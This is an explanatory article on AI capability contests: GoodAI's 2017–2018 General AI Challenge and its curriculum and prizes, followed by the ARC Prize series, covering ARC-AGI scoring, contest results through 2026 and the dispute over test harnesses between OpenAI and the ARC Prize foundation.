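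Buss doubted that any of this would work. He had tried the single-character task and couldn't solve it, although the rule was clear as soon as he read the program's code. He argued that there were too many possible rules for an agent, or even a person, to find the right one from such sparse rewards in the time allowed. He also didn't see how micro-tasks could teach a concept such as adding two numbers. If they couldn't, success on the secret tasks would depend on whether a programmer happened to have built in the right concepts.

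Poliak replied that GoodAI had tested the curriculum on people. Some didn't get past the initial tasks, but no task remained unsolved. People found the advanced tasks easier than the early ones because they could draw on what they already knew. He promised that GoodAI would do its best to increase the difficulty of the secret tasks in small steps. But he agreed with Buss that developing the right curriculum was half of the problem, and said that GoodAI did not yet have one that would lead up to the hardest examples in its specification, which involved evaluating formulas and answering simple questions about a world of blocks.

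Buss's worry about built-in concepts is related to the problem of hard-coding, in which a programmer writes the rules of the public tasks into an agent. Feyereisl and colleagues conceded that this was possible for both the micro-tasks and the mini-tasks. To guard against it, they evaluated the agents on a different, secret curriculum. An agent hard-coded to "find the character that earns a reward and repeat it" would fail a secret task that rewards alternating between two characters, because it has no means of learning a better rule. An agent that can learn should need some time on the new task but eventually solve it.

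The challenge's formal description defines the public curriculum and the evaluation curriculum as two samples from a wide range of possible curricula. It acknowledges that one sample might not be enough to show entrants the whole range, and that they might have to write their own practice curricula. This was a considerable demand, given how much trouble GoodAI itself had designing curricula.

GoodAI made the secret curriculum by modifying and extending the public one, and described its tasks as "similar, but not identical". An agent that contains a list of answers should fail on the new tasks, but an agent with more flexible built-in knowledge is less certain to fail. Poliak had said that an agent with an ordinary parser's abilities could process the language in the hardest examples. A parser is the part of a programming tool that breaks code down into its components. A programmer could therefore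 write a parser into an agent and gain an advantage on tasks that nobody outside GoodAI had seen.

GoodAI also applied a "scrambler" to the secret curriculum to encourage general solutions, but it did not describe how the scrambler worked. The scrambler made the evaluation much harder, and GoodAI ran the agents with and without it for comparison. After the round, GoodAI considered repeating its tests on people with the scrambler on, to remove many of the human biases from the tasks. A person who sees the words "description" and "verify" already knows roughly what to do, and so does an agent whose programmer has written in their meaning. Removing such clues should make that agent's position closer to that of an agent that has to learn everything.

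### Ordering tasks by complexity

A curriculum is only gradual if its tasks are in the right order, and Feyereisl and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that did not depend on a designer's judgement. They proposed statistical complexity, which is the amount of information about a process's past that an observer must store to predict the process as well as possible. The measure comes from computational mechanics, a subfield of physics that studies structure and information processing in natural systems.

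Feyereisl and colleagues used the version of the theory in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014), which illustrates it with a process that alternates between 0 and 1 forever. To predict the next symbol, an observer needs to know only the last one. Histories that end in 0 all lead to one future, and histories that end in 1 all lead to another, so the possible histories fall into two groups, called causal states. The process spends half its time in each state, so its statistical complexity, the information needed to record which state it is in, is exactly 1 bit.

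A biased coin has a complexity of zero. Earlier tosses don't help anyone predict the next one, so all histories belong to a single state and there is nothing to store. The coin is much harder to predict than the alternating sequence, but it has less structure. In general, if a process spends a fraction p<sub>i</sub> of its time in state i, the complexity is

C = -Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

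Another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples never produces two 0s in a row and is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1 after a 1. It also has two states, but it spends two thirds of its time in one of them. This makes the state easier to guess, so the complexity is slightly lower, at about 0.918 bits.

A task in the challenge is more complicated than these sequences because the environment's output depends on what the agent does. The extended version of the theory therefore uses the joint history of the agent's replies and the environment's output. Two histories belong to the same state if the environment would behave the same way after both, whatever the agent did next. The complexity then varies with the agent's behaviour, so Feyereisl and colleagues suggested taking the upper limit over all possible patterns of behaviour to get a figure that depends only on the task.

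With such figures, GoodAI could have checked whether each task in the curriculum was more complex than the one before. Feyereisl and colleagues also suggested comparing the state diagrams of neighbouring tasks, because a gradual learner might reuse any part they share. They drew simplified diagrams for a few tasks and pointed out apparent overlaps between two consecutive ones. But they left it to future work to calculate the tasks' complexity explicitly and use it to build better curricula. In 2017, the definition's requirement of "increasing complexity" therefore rested on the designers' own judgement of which tasks were harder.

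The calculation probably would not have solved the problem either. Statistical complexity measures how much an observer has to remember once it knows how a process works, not how hard the process is to figure out. Buss's task requires an agent to remember just one character, yet he could not solve it, and GoodAI's human testers found the early tasks harder than the later ones. Another drawback is that the diagrams have separate states for the number of correct answers the agent has given in a row, so raising the required run from five to ten would add states without changing the rule the agent has to learn.

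### The prizes

Rosa announced $50,000 in prizes for the round, out of a planned $5 million for the whole multi-year challenge. The quantitative prize, for the fewest steps, was worth $30,000, with $15,000 for first place, $10,000 for second and $5,000 for third. GoodAI intended to award it by what it called black-box testing, with no jury and no examination of how an agent worked. This kept personal opinion out of the ranking, but left the secret tasks and the scrambler as the only protection against a hard-coded agent winning.

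The other $20,000 was for the "best idea", with $10,000 for first place, $7,000 for second and $3,000 for third. A jury chose these winners by reading the entrants' papers and examining their designs, so a team could win even if its agent failed the curriculum.

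## What became of the General AI Challenge?

Nobody passed the first round. Rosa reported on 30 September 2017 that more than 500 people from 56 countries had registered, but GoodAI received only 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. The best agent completed almost 25% of the secret evaluation tasks, so GoodAI did not award the $30,000 quantitative prize.

Agents could not skip tasks, so the best one presumably got stuck about a quarter of the way through the curriculum. Some spent the full 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI's main account of the round gives only the 25% figure, with no separate results for the runs with and without the scrambler, so it is hard to tell how much the scrambler contributed to the failure.

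All 13 submissions were still eligible for the "best idea" prize. Some of GoodAI's staff first read the papers without looking at how the agents had performed, and the team drew up a shortlist of six. The four highest-scoring papers came from the entrants whose agents had performed best. If paper quality were unrelated to agent performance, four papers picked at random from the eight submissions with agents would match the four best performers only one time in 70. This is some evidence that the readers could recognise a promising design, although it might only mean that the more careful entrants wrote both better papers and better code.

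The final jury consisted of GoodAI staff and four outsiders, including Tomas Mikolov, whose team at Facebook had proposed the kindergarten for machines. Jurors could see the agents' results on the curriculum and on some additional tests for gradual learning. Each gave points to three favourites. Four submissions came out ahead, but the jury found them closely comparable and thought they all needed more work to show that they were on the way to robust gradual learning. It named no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among the four. This was in effect a consolation prize, although Poliak had told Buss in March that there would be none.

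The finalists were Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer and AI hobbyist; Andreas Ipp, a theoretical physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher at the University of Miyazaki. Ipp received the most points and also won a graphics card. Del Campo Novales found the contest two months before the deadline and worked on his agent for almost 150 hours in his spare time. He said his submission "was not yet what I wanted it to be".

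### Why the agents got stuck

*MagicHaskeller-based Incrementally Learning Agent* (Katayama, 2018), written by one of the finalists, explains in some detail what went wrong. It describes an agent that searches for short programs that turn the environment's text into the correct reply. The agent builds these programs from a library of simple functions, such as one that removes the first few characters of a text, and tries the shortest combinations first. When a combination proves useful, the agent can add it to the library as a single function, so later searches can find longer programs without reassembling every part.

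This is quite close to what GoodAI meant by gradual learning. As an invented example, suppose an agent has to find a program made of six functions from a library of 20. There are 20<sup>6</sup>, or 64 million, possible sequences. If the agent has already learned three of the six as one unit, it needs only four pieces from a library of 21, which leaves about 194,000 sequences.

Katayama expected the agent to handle the text tasks up to the one labelled Micro 12. It got stuck at Micro 7.2, which it could have solved by deleting everything before the first space in the input. Instead, the agent found a rule that looked up the input in a table of earlier feedback and deleted everything before the first space in that feedback. This rule also gives correct answers, but only once the table has filled up, and the environment switched to a new instance before that happened.

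He mostly blamed his own design. The search should have penalised a lookup table more than a direct rule, but he did not have time to change his software. He also thought he had built in too many specialised functions under the name of "instinct". Some were for tasks from Micro 8 onward, and the agent never used them. The built-in knowledge was of little help here, although GoodAI had worried that such knowledge would let an agent pass without learning.

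GoodAI acknowledged in its list of lessons that the environment was also partly to blame. Some of the earlier tasks had switched instances sooner than participants wanted. The round was not meant to test learning from very little data, so GoodAI planned to let instances run longer. It also planned to restrict messages to printable characters, because the 256-value interface had caused unnecessary technical difficulties.

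GoodAI was also considering two changes to the way it ran the contest. A leaderboard with automatic scoring would keep people motivated over the six months, and an early cut-off would give the full 24 hours of computing only to agents that reached a certain task in a given time. It decided to use only objective tests in future rounds that involved programming, because judging technical proposals on limited information had been harder than expected.

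The last decision has a drawback, because with only the objective tests, the first round would have ended without an award. An early cut-off would save computing time, but it would also stop any agent that starts slowly and then speeds up, as a gradual learner might. A leaderboard showing how many tasks each agent completed would have been more useful for measuring partial progress.

Buss had predicted in his comments under Rosa's launch post that nobody would write a program that solved all the tasks. He was right, but the result doesn't settle his argument with Poliak about whether micro-tasks can teach concepts such as number and addition. Buss had asked GoodAI for a set of micro-tasks that would lead to its hardest examples, and expected that designing one would be harder than building the AI. Poliak pointed out that the public micro-tasks already taught some basic logic, such as "and"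 and "or", and hoped that an agent able to learn from one curriculum would be flexible enough for another. GoodAI would have needed agents that got through most of the micro-tasks to test whether they could then master the harder ones, and no agent got that far.

The results better fit Buss's complaint about sparse rewards and short time limits. Katayama's agent ran out of time in one instance, although it had already found a working rule. Buss thought people and machines learn more efficiently from examples and by asking questions.

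Gradual learning was too hard for these eight agents, but the test was too flawed and the entrants too few to show how far the field was from it in 2017. Some agents were stuck on the first task, and GoodAI itself found faults in the interface and the timing. At least one finalist had worked on his agent in his spare time, and none of the four finalists worked at a leading AI lab. A well-funded team might have got much further or failed at the same point. A second attempt with the faults corrected would have been much more informative.

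### An essay contest on the AI race

In its next round, GoodAI turned from gradual learning to the race to build general AI. It asked for ways to avoid the harms of such a race, in which developers might neglect safety or a small group might keep the benefits for themselves. GoodAI had planned to start the round in November 2017, but according to its *Solving the AI Race*, the round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. Entrants could submit policy proposals, roadmaps or frameworks for analysing the problem, with a summary of at most two pages and an optional longer text.

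This round drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions, or about 30 submissions per 100 registrations, compared with fewer than three per 100 in the first round. People could enter as teams and submit more than once, so these are not exact completion rates, but the gap is large. Writing an essay takes much less work than building an agent that can learn, and an agent can also crash or get stuck on the first task. This suggests that the first round attracted plenty of interest but lost most people between registering and submitting.

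GoodAI staff read the essays and passed an anonymised shortlist to five judges. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names them as Danit Gal of Keio University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, the investor Rodolfo Rosini and Rosa himself. They scored each essay from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- *Impact* was the essay's potential to improve the chances of a good future for humanity.
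- *Feasibility* was how practical the proposal would be to carry out.
- *Acceptance* was how likely the people and organisations involved would be to agree to it.
- *Integrity* was how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage.
- *Novelty* was whether anyone had suggested it before.

Six entries won a total of $15,000. Three received $3,000 each: an essay by Kesavan Athimoolam on mitigating the problems of an AI race, a classification of global solutions to AI safety by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a theory of international coordination by Ehrik Aldana. The three runners-up received $2,000 each: David Klimek's framework for managing risks from AI, Gordon Worley's proposal on self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho's proposal for a guild of AI engineers.

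GoodAI's surviving results page, *Round results*, lists Klimek twice, once among the top three, which therefore has four names, and once among the runners-up. This is an editing mistake. The prizes on that list would add up to $18,000, and the biography under Klimek's first entry is Denkenberger's, which is missing from his own entry. It describes a mechanical engineer in Alaska who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after disasters. *Solving the AI Race Finalists* (Worley, 2018) reproduces the winners from GoodAI's original announcement and lists Klimek only as a runner-up.

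The judges concluded that none of the essays offered a complete and robust solution. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, said the aim at this stage had been to collect as diverse a set of ideas as possible, and that the next round would probably use concrete performance indicators and test how robust the solutions were. Such a test would have been difficult to design, because an organiser can't try out a treaty or a guild to see whether it prevents a race, the way they can run an agent on a secret task.

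Five of the winners discussed their ideas at a conference in Prague that August, and Yampolskiy invited the entrants to submit papers to a special issue of a journal. These are reasonable results for an essay contest, but the round did not test any ability of an AI system, so it was not the kind of second step after gradual learning planned in the roadmap. The Challenge therefore produced no evidence on whether passing one milestone makes it easier for a system to pass the next.

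### The rounds GoodAI planned next

GoodAI intended to repeat the gradual learning round in 2018. It had planned to publish the evaluation tasks once the evaluation was over, but it published only those that agents had solved and kept the others secret so that it could reuse them. George Mamakos had stated the original plan on GoodAI's behalf in reply to a reader of Rosa's launch post, who worried that the company might keep a successful program for itself and announce that nobody had won. Mamakos also said that entrants were free to publish their work.

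Keeping the tasks secret made sense while a repeat was expected, but the repeat probably never happened. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, a later overview, describes the Challenge as having two rounds, Gradual Learning and Solving the AI Race. It gives a total of 72 submissions, which equals the 13 from the first round plus the 59 from the second. It also gives a total of 698 registrations, and subtracting the 194 for the essay contest leaves 504, which matches the "over 500" that Rosa reported for the first round. A repeat in 2018 should have raised both totals.

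GoodAI's plans for 2020 also suggest that it had not repeated a round before then, because it called the one announced for that year the "3rd Round." This round was to focus on Badger, an architecture that GoodAI had introduced in 2019. A Badger agent consists of many smaller agents that use the same neural network but have different internal states, and they solve a task by communicating with one another. GoodAI hoped that such a system could acquire gradual learning and several other properties.

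In the first round, in 2017, entrants could use any design they liked, and GoodAI tested only what the agent could do. The 2020 round would have asked people to develop Badger, GoodAI's own approach, so its results would have shown more about Badger than about the field's progress toward a milestone. That round probably didn't take place either. The summary of Rosa's *Review of 2020 & Plans for 2021* (2021) mentions new developments on Badger but no third round, and GoodAI's *Collaborations* lists only two projects, its research grants and the Animal-AI Olympics. The Animal-AI Olympics was a 2019 contest, run by other institutions with GoodAI's support, that tested agents on tasks from animal cognition research.

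GoodAI's accounts of the Challenge mention no later test of language models on the gradual learning tasks. A good score on the public tasks would be hard to interpret, because today's language models already understand the English in them and may have seen the tasks during training, since they have been online since 2017. The unpublished tasks, with the scrambler on, would be a better test. Even then, a model that solved every task immediately would show that it had the skills but not that it had learned them gradually.

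### How much of the $5 million did GoodAI pay?

The two rounds paid out $22,000 in cash prizes, $7,000 in the first and $15,000 in the second. This is less than 0.5% of the $5 million that Rosa had allocated for the multi-year Challenge. GoodAI's overview says the fund was "established for disbursement" but doesn't give the total disbursed, which may be more than the documented $22,000.

GoodAI spent considerably more on research grants. VentureBeat reported that the company had awarded over $650,000 to nine projects, an average of about $72,000 each, and that all the money came from Rosa. Some recipients worked on subjects close to gradual learning. Deepak Pathak of Carnegie Mellon University studies how curiosity can drive learning, and Ferran Alet, a doctoral student at MIT, wanted to build a model that can handle new tasks with little data.

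Will Millership, GoodAI's PR manager, told VentureBeat that human-level AI was too big a task for any single researcher or group, so the company believed in "collaboration -- and not competition". This was quite a change from 2017, when Rosa wanted outsiders to compete on the company's milestones. Millership did not say whether the failed first round had prompted the change.

The total later reached $900,000, according to GoodAI, which has since stopped giving new grants. Applicants had to show how their project would advance the ideas behind Badger. GoodAI expected projects to last one to two years. It paid in instalments and asked for progress reports every six months. Researchers could therefore get paid for work that was still far from passing any test, which the quantitative prize had ruled out. The grants led to published papers, including one on a large benchmark for systems that find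 programs from a few examples, as Katayama's agent does.

No source shows whether the grants came out of the $5 million fund. If all of them did, GoodAI paid out about $922,000 of it, or 18%. If none did, the documented share remains below half a percent.

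## How has the ARC Prize worked as a staged series?

The ARC Prize also set out to test how efficiently a system learns, but without a long curriculum like GoodAI's. Each ARC puzzle is a separate, small learning problem, so a program that fails one goes on to the next, and even a weak entry gets a score.

The series rests on a definition that Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. By his definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

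generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from that experience. Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up playing equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after a million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, unless its programmers had written most of the strategy into it, which would make its priors large and lower its score.

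The full formula depends on the length of the shortest program that can do a given job, which nobody can compute in general, so it can't be used to score a real system. As a practical substitute, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, which keeps both priors and experience small. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each puzzle is unique, so memorised answers don't help, and each comes with only a few examples, so there is little data for statistical pattern matching. Solving one requires only "core knowledge", a psychologists' term for the basic understanding of objects, shapes and space that people have without schooling.

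### From one rule to several

In one of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each input is a black grid with green lines, some of which form closed loops. The output is the same grid with every black cell inside a loop turned yellow. The solver sees several such pairs, then has to produce the output for a new grid. Most people see the rule almost at once. A program has to find it among many other rules that partly fit the examples, such as turning a cell yellow if it has green cells on two sides.

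People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but AI took years to do well. In the first contest, held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, 913 teams competed for $20,000 in prizes. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written grid operations. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and its much more capable successor GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For several years, a narrow program outscored models with far broader abilities, as Goertzel and Wigmore had feared would happen on intermediate tests.

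That changed in December 2024 with o3, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 75.7% within a cost limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version on the public ARC puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different model. Even so, the test now had little room left to measure further progress, after four years in which language models had barely improved on it.

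ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but a solver may now have to apply several rules in sequence or work out that a shape stands for something. For example, a puzzle might contain a small key showing what colour a shape should become based on how many holes it has. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's contest, says that between two and ten people attempted each one. People could solve all of the puzzles, but they needed about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as for the previous version.

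The foundation replaced ARC-AGI-2 as its main benchmark for a different reason. It believed that AI companies' models were getting good at ARC puzzles through practice, whether or not the companies intended it. A model can make up new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles contain little that is new to the model, even though nobody has leaked them.

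The foundation's evidence came from Google's model Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the foundation gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that Gemini had been exposed to ARC data, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been online since 2019. It doesn't show how much of Gemini's score depended on that exposure, because a model could have learned the colour code and still have to work out each rule.

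The foundation held a 30-day preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, while the ARC-AGI-2 contest was still running. The ARC-AGI-2 winner eventually scored 24%. The stages of the series have therefore followed the progress of the strongest commercial models more than that of the contest's own entrants.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In an invented example, the keys move a small square around a maze with a door, which stays shut until the square passes over a tile that changes the square's colour. The player has to discover by trial and error what the keys do, what the tile does and that the goal is to reach the door.

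The grid puzzles never tested this kind of exploration, since they gave the solver all the information at the start. The foundation says the games require the solver to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. The games are turn-based so that quick reactions don't matter. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go".

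Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To rule out luck, they wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they relaxed this for the introductory levels.

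At a centre in San Francisco, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

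The score depends on how many actions a system uses, because the foundation treats efficiency as the mark of intelligence. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI used. The level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)<sup>2</sup>.

The baseline is the performance of a strong but not exceptional tester, such as the third best of the four or five people who completed the level. An AI that uses as many actions as this tester scores 100% for the level. With twice as many it scores 25%, and with ten times as many it scores 1%. Because the formula squares the ratio of the tester's actions to the AI's, blind trial and error scores close to zero. The formula allows up to 132% on a single level for very efficient play, although the foundation describes the maximum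 as 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%,

although it completed three levels out of five. A separate cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. For three completed levels, the cap is 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

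Testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a run once the model has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person. A model can complete some levels and still score near zero. For example, one that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using five times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.27%.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.26% comes from the efficiency formula, while the 100% means that every game was solved by people, though possibly by only two of ten testers for some games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Even so, the gap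 between people and AI in March was enormous, but a system can score well below 100% and still play more efficiently than a typical person.

### Rules of the contest

According to *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for entrants, ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles and three further sets of 120. One set is public, so that people can check their own programs, and the other two are hidden. ARC-AGI-3 also has hidden sets, and their games are deliberately unlike the public ones. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who won a prize in June, noted that results on the public games were a poor predictor of leaderboard results.

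Entries run offline on Kaggle's computers within a budget. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 for 120 grid puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that ran for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2, and for nine hours on a single, more powerful one for ARC-AGI-3. These limits stop a team from winning by spending more on computing. They also keep out the largest models, even ones anyone can download.

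Teams must publish their code before they receive their official private scores. Third-party code can keep its own licence if that licence allows public sharing. In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its work, so the first-place prize went to an entry that scored 53.5%.

For three years, the target on the grid puzzles was 85%. The high-compute version of o3 passed that score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but it won no prize because it was neither open nor cheap enough. ARC Prize responded by promising to keep offering the grand prize until someone built an efficient open-source system that reached 85%. It then moved the target to ARC-AGI-2, which made the grand prize much harder to win.

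ARC-AGI-3 had two milestone checkpoints in 2026, each with $37,500 in prize money. ARC Prize split the June prize between three entrants. Tufa Labs won $25,000 for a small open model that plays by writing and running code, an entrant named Reki won $10,000, and Murad won $2,500. The announcement gave no scores, so the checkpoint doesn't show how far the field had progressed by mid-year. It did make working programs available to everyone, and ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy one. The September prize had the same terms.

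### Results of the contests

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and the technology news site Paktechstan reported them in detail two days later. Its report doesn't mention who won the second milestone prize. The best scores of the main contests so far are:

| Year | Benchmark | Teams | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% |
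| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 in both 2026 contests | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | (see above) | 72.56% |

During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The organisers also kept a second leaderboard for systems that could use commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing power. Scores there rose at about the same pace, which surprised the organisers. Before o3, bigger budgets and models evidently did not help much.

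The fall to 24.03% in 2025 reflects the harder test. A team at the chip maker NVIDIA came first with that score, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize lists the next four teams at 16.5%, 12.6%, 6.7% and 6.5%. All five were far below the 85% target.

A year later, four teams had passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. Since the 2025 and 2026 contests both used ARC-AGI-2, the rise from 24.03% to 91.25% is the best measure the series offers of how much its entries have improved. They improved partly because people who never entered released better open models for teams to build on. Frieder's system, for instance, used a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. But a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% there,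 which is more than the 2025 winner scored on the private set.

The four teams above 85% shared a bonus of $150,000. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. ARC Prize had dropped the threshold for that prize and decided to pay it in 2026 regardless, because this was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. In all, Chen received about $450,000 from the awards for scores and papers, out of the nearly $1 million that ARC Prize paid.

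Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, even though it had published its program in June, when its rivals could copy it. Chen came second. Frieder reports a higher score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard, but that leaderboard uses different games from the ones that decide the prizes. Nobody reached 100%, so the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

Interest in the contest grew a great deal. The 2026 total of 8,466 teams is nearly six times the 2025 total, though it covers two competitions and may count some teams twice. Submissions to the paper prize rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

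### Frontier models catch up

The commercial models that the foundation tests separately improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still below 1% in the spring. The later results look like this:

| 2026 | Model | Official or standard setup | With provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
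| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup. Paktechstan lists the score as 81.2%, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% in November. Either figure puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

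The winning contest entry's 72.56% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% because the scores come from different sets of games. Contest teams may also design their software for ARC-AGI-3, while the official leaderboard is meant for models without such preparation.

The table has its last column because people disagree about what that preparation includes. Under its original no-harness policy, the foundation used the same short instruction to tell every model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. Results from special harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation does not verify.

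The foundation had a good reason to be strict. A program it had released scores 100% on the public games just by replaying moves people had made. Other harnesses help in less obvious ways. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described one that gives a model a sensible strategy for unknown games instead of leaving the model to devise its own: write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it.

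### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI raised a different objection. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. The foundation had already studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported, attributed their failure to recurring mistakes in reasoning. After looking at some of Sol's runs, OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the test software.

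OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The company's own products keep this reasoning in the conversation, but the official harness deleted it after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol also lost its early discoveries.

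OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised a conversation that grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI suggested that anyone comparing models use these settings, since they match how people use its products.

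OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the experiment is convincing on its main point because the score nearly tripled with the same model and games, and neither setting contains any information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI measured its figure on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for the official scores. Even on the official harness, Sol scored considerably higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. The experiment therefore shows that the official test had lowered Sol's score, but not which model was better.

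ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI argued that identical treatment can still favour one company over another. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

Chollet then allowed some harnesses but still ruled out anything made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. General-purpose settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that companies would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this was acceptable as long as the settings and the cost were clear.

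This rule is easy to apply to the cases that prompted it. It allows retained reasoning and compaction, but not a harness full of advice on how to play the games. It will be harder to apply to a general feature that a company builds or improves because it noticed that the feature helps on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, which would make ideas that were once off limits part of the model.

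### One model, two scores

By September the foundation was reporting results from both its standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it selects. The adapter retains the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had asked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The whole test cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

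With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort, rising from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. The maximum-effort run cost little more than half as much as the medium one because Astra finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, effort made little difference. All the runs from medium to maximum scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none.

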